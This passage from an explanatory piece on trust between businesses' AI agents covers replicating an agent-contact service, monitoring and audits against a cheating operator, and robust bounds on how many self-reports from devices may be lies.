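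The 99% loss of throughput matters mainly for a busy service. With agents and servers spread across several continents, setting up contact between two agents was estimated to take about 2.5 seconds with full replication and 0.3 seconds without it. The agents' language models ran for between 8 and 34 seconds during the tasks, so B's purchasing system could easily wait another two seconds. Laws and colleagues also propose replicating only the part of the service that handles the most sensitive agents.

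Monitoring detected every attack in the test after a short delay. It relies on the cloud operator to supply a complete record of the traffic and a trustworthy view of the database. That may be reasonable if an outsider has broken into the service, but not if the operator is cheating.

In an audit, a user might try to register with invalid credentials or contact an agent the user has just revoked, both of which should fail. Like the spot checks described earlier, audits work only if the service can't recognize the auditor, and they will probably miss an attacker who misbehaves only once. The test attacker misbehaved on 30% of requests, so three useful probes every 15 seconds would expose it three to four times a minute on average. An audit that catches an unauthorized contact can't undo what the agents have already told each other.

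Full replication, like the replicated counters described earlier, protects B only if different parties run the copies. If there are four copies, A can run at most one without putting B at risk.

### What B learns about A

Suppose a larger pool of 1,000 devices answers a simpler question, whether the check found any unsafe action last month, and 60 answer yes. B assumes that at most 100 are lying. All 60 yes answers could be false, or 100 of the no answers could be, so the true number is between 0 and 160, or 0% to 16% of the devices. If B could justify a limit of 10 liars, the range would narrow to between 50 and 70. This bound holds whichever devices lie, so B can use it to decide whether the check's users as a group deserve better credit terms.

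A robust rule doesn't tell B whether A is among the liars. It limits how much any one report can change the result, so the result will be nearly the same whether A's report is true or false. Looking for outliers doesn't help much either, because A can report whatever is normal. In the ten-device example, a liar who reported 4 would be very close to the median, and Krum might choose its report as the best of the ten.

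B could use the group's rate as a starting estimate for A, but only if A resembles the other firms. If A is short of cash and wants €18,000 of components on credit, it has an unusually strong reason to cheat, and nine honest reports from other firms don't make A less likely to do so. B needs evidence about A's own server and debts before shipping.
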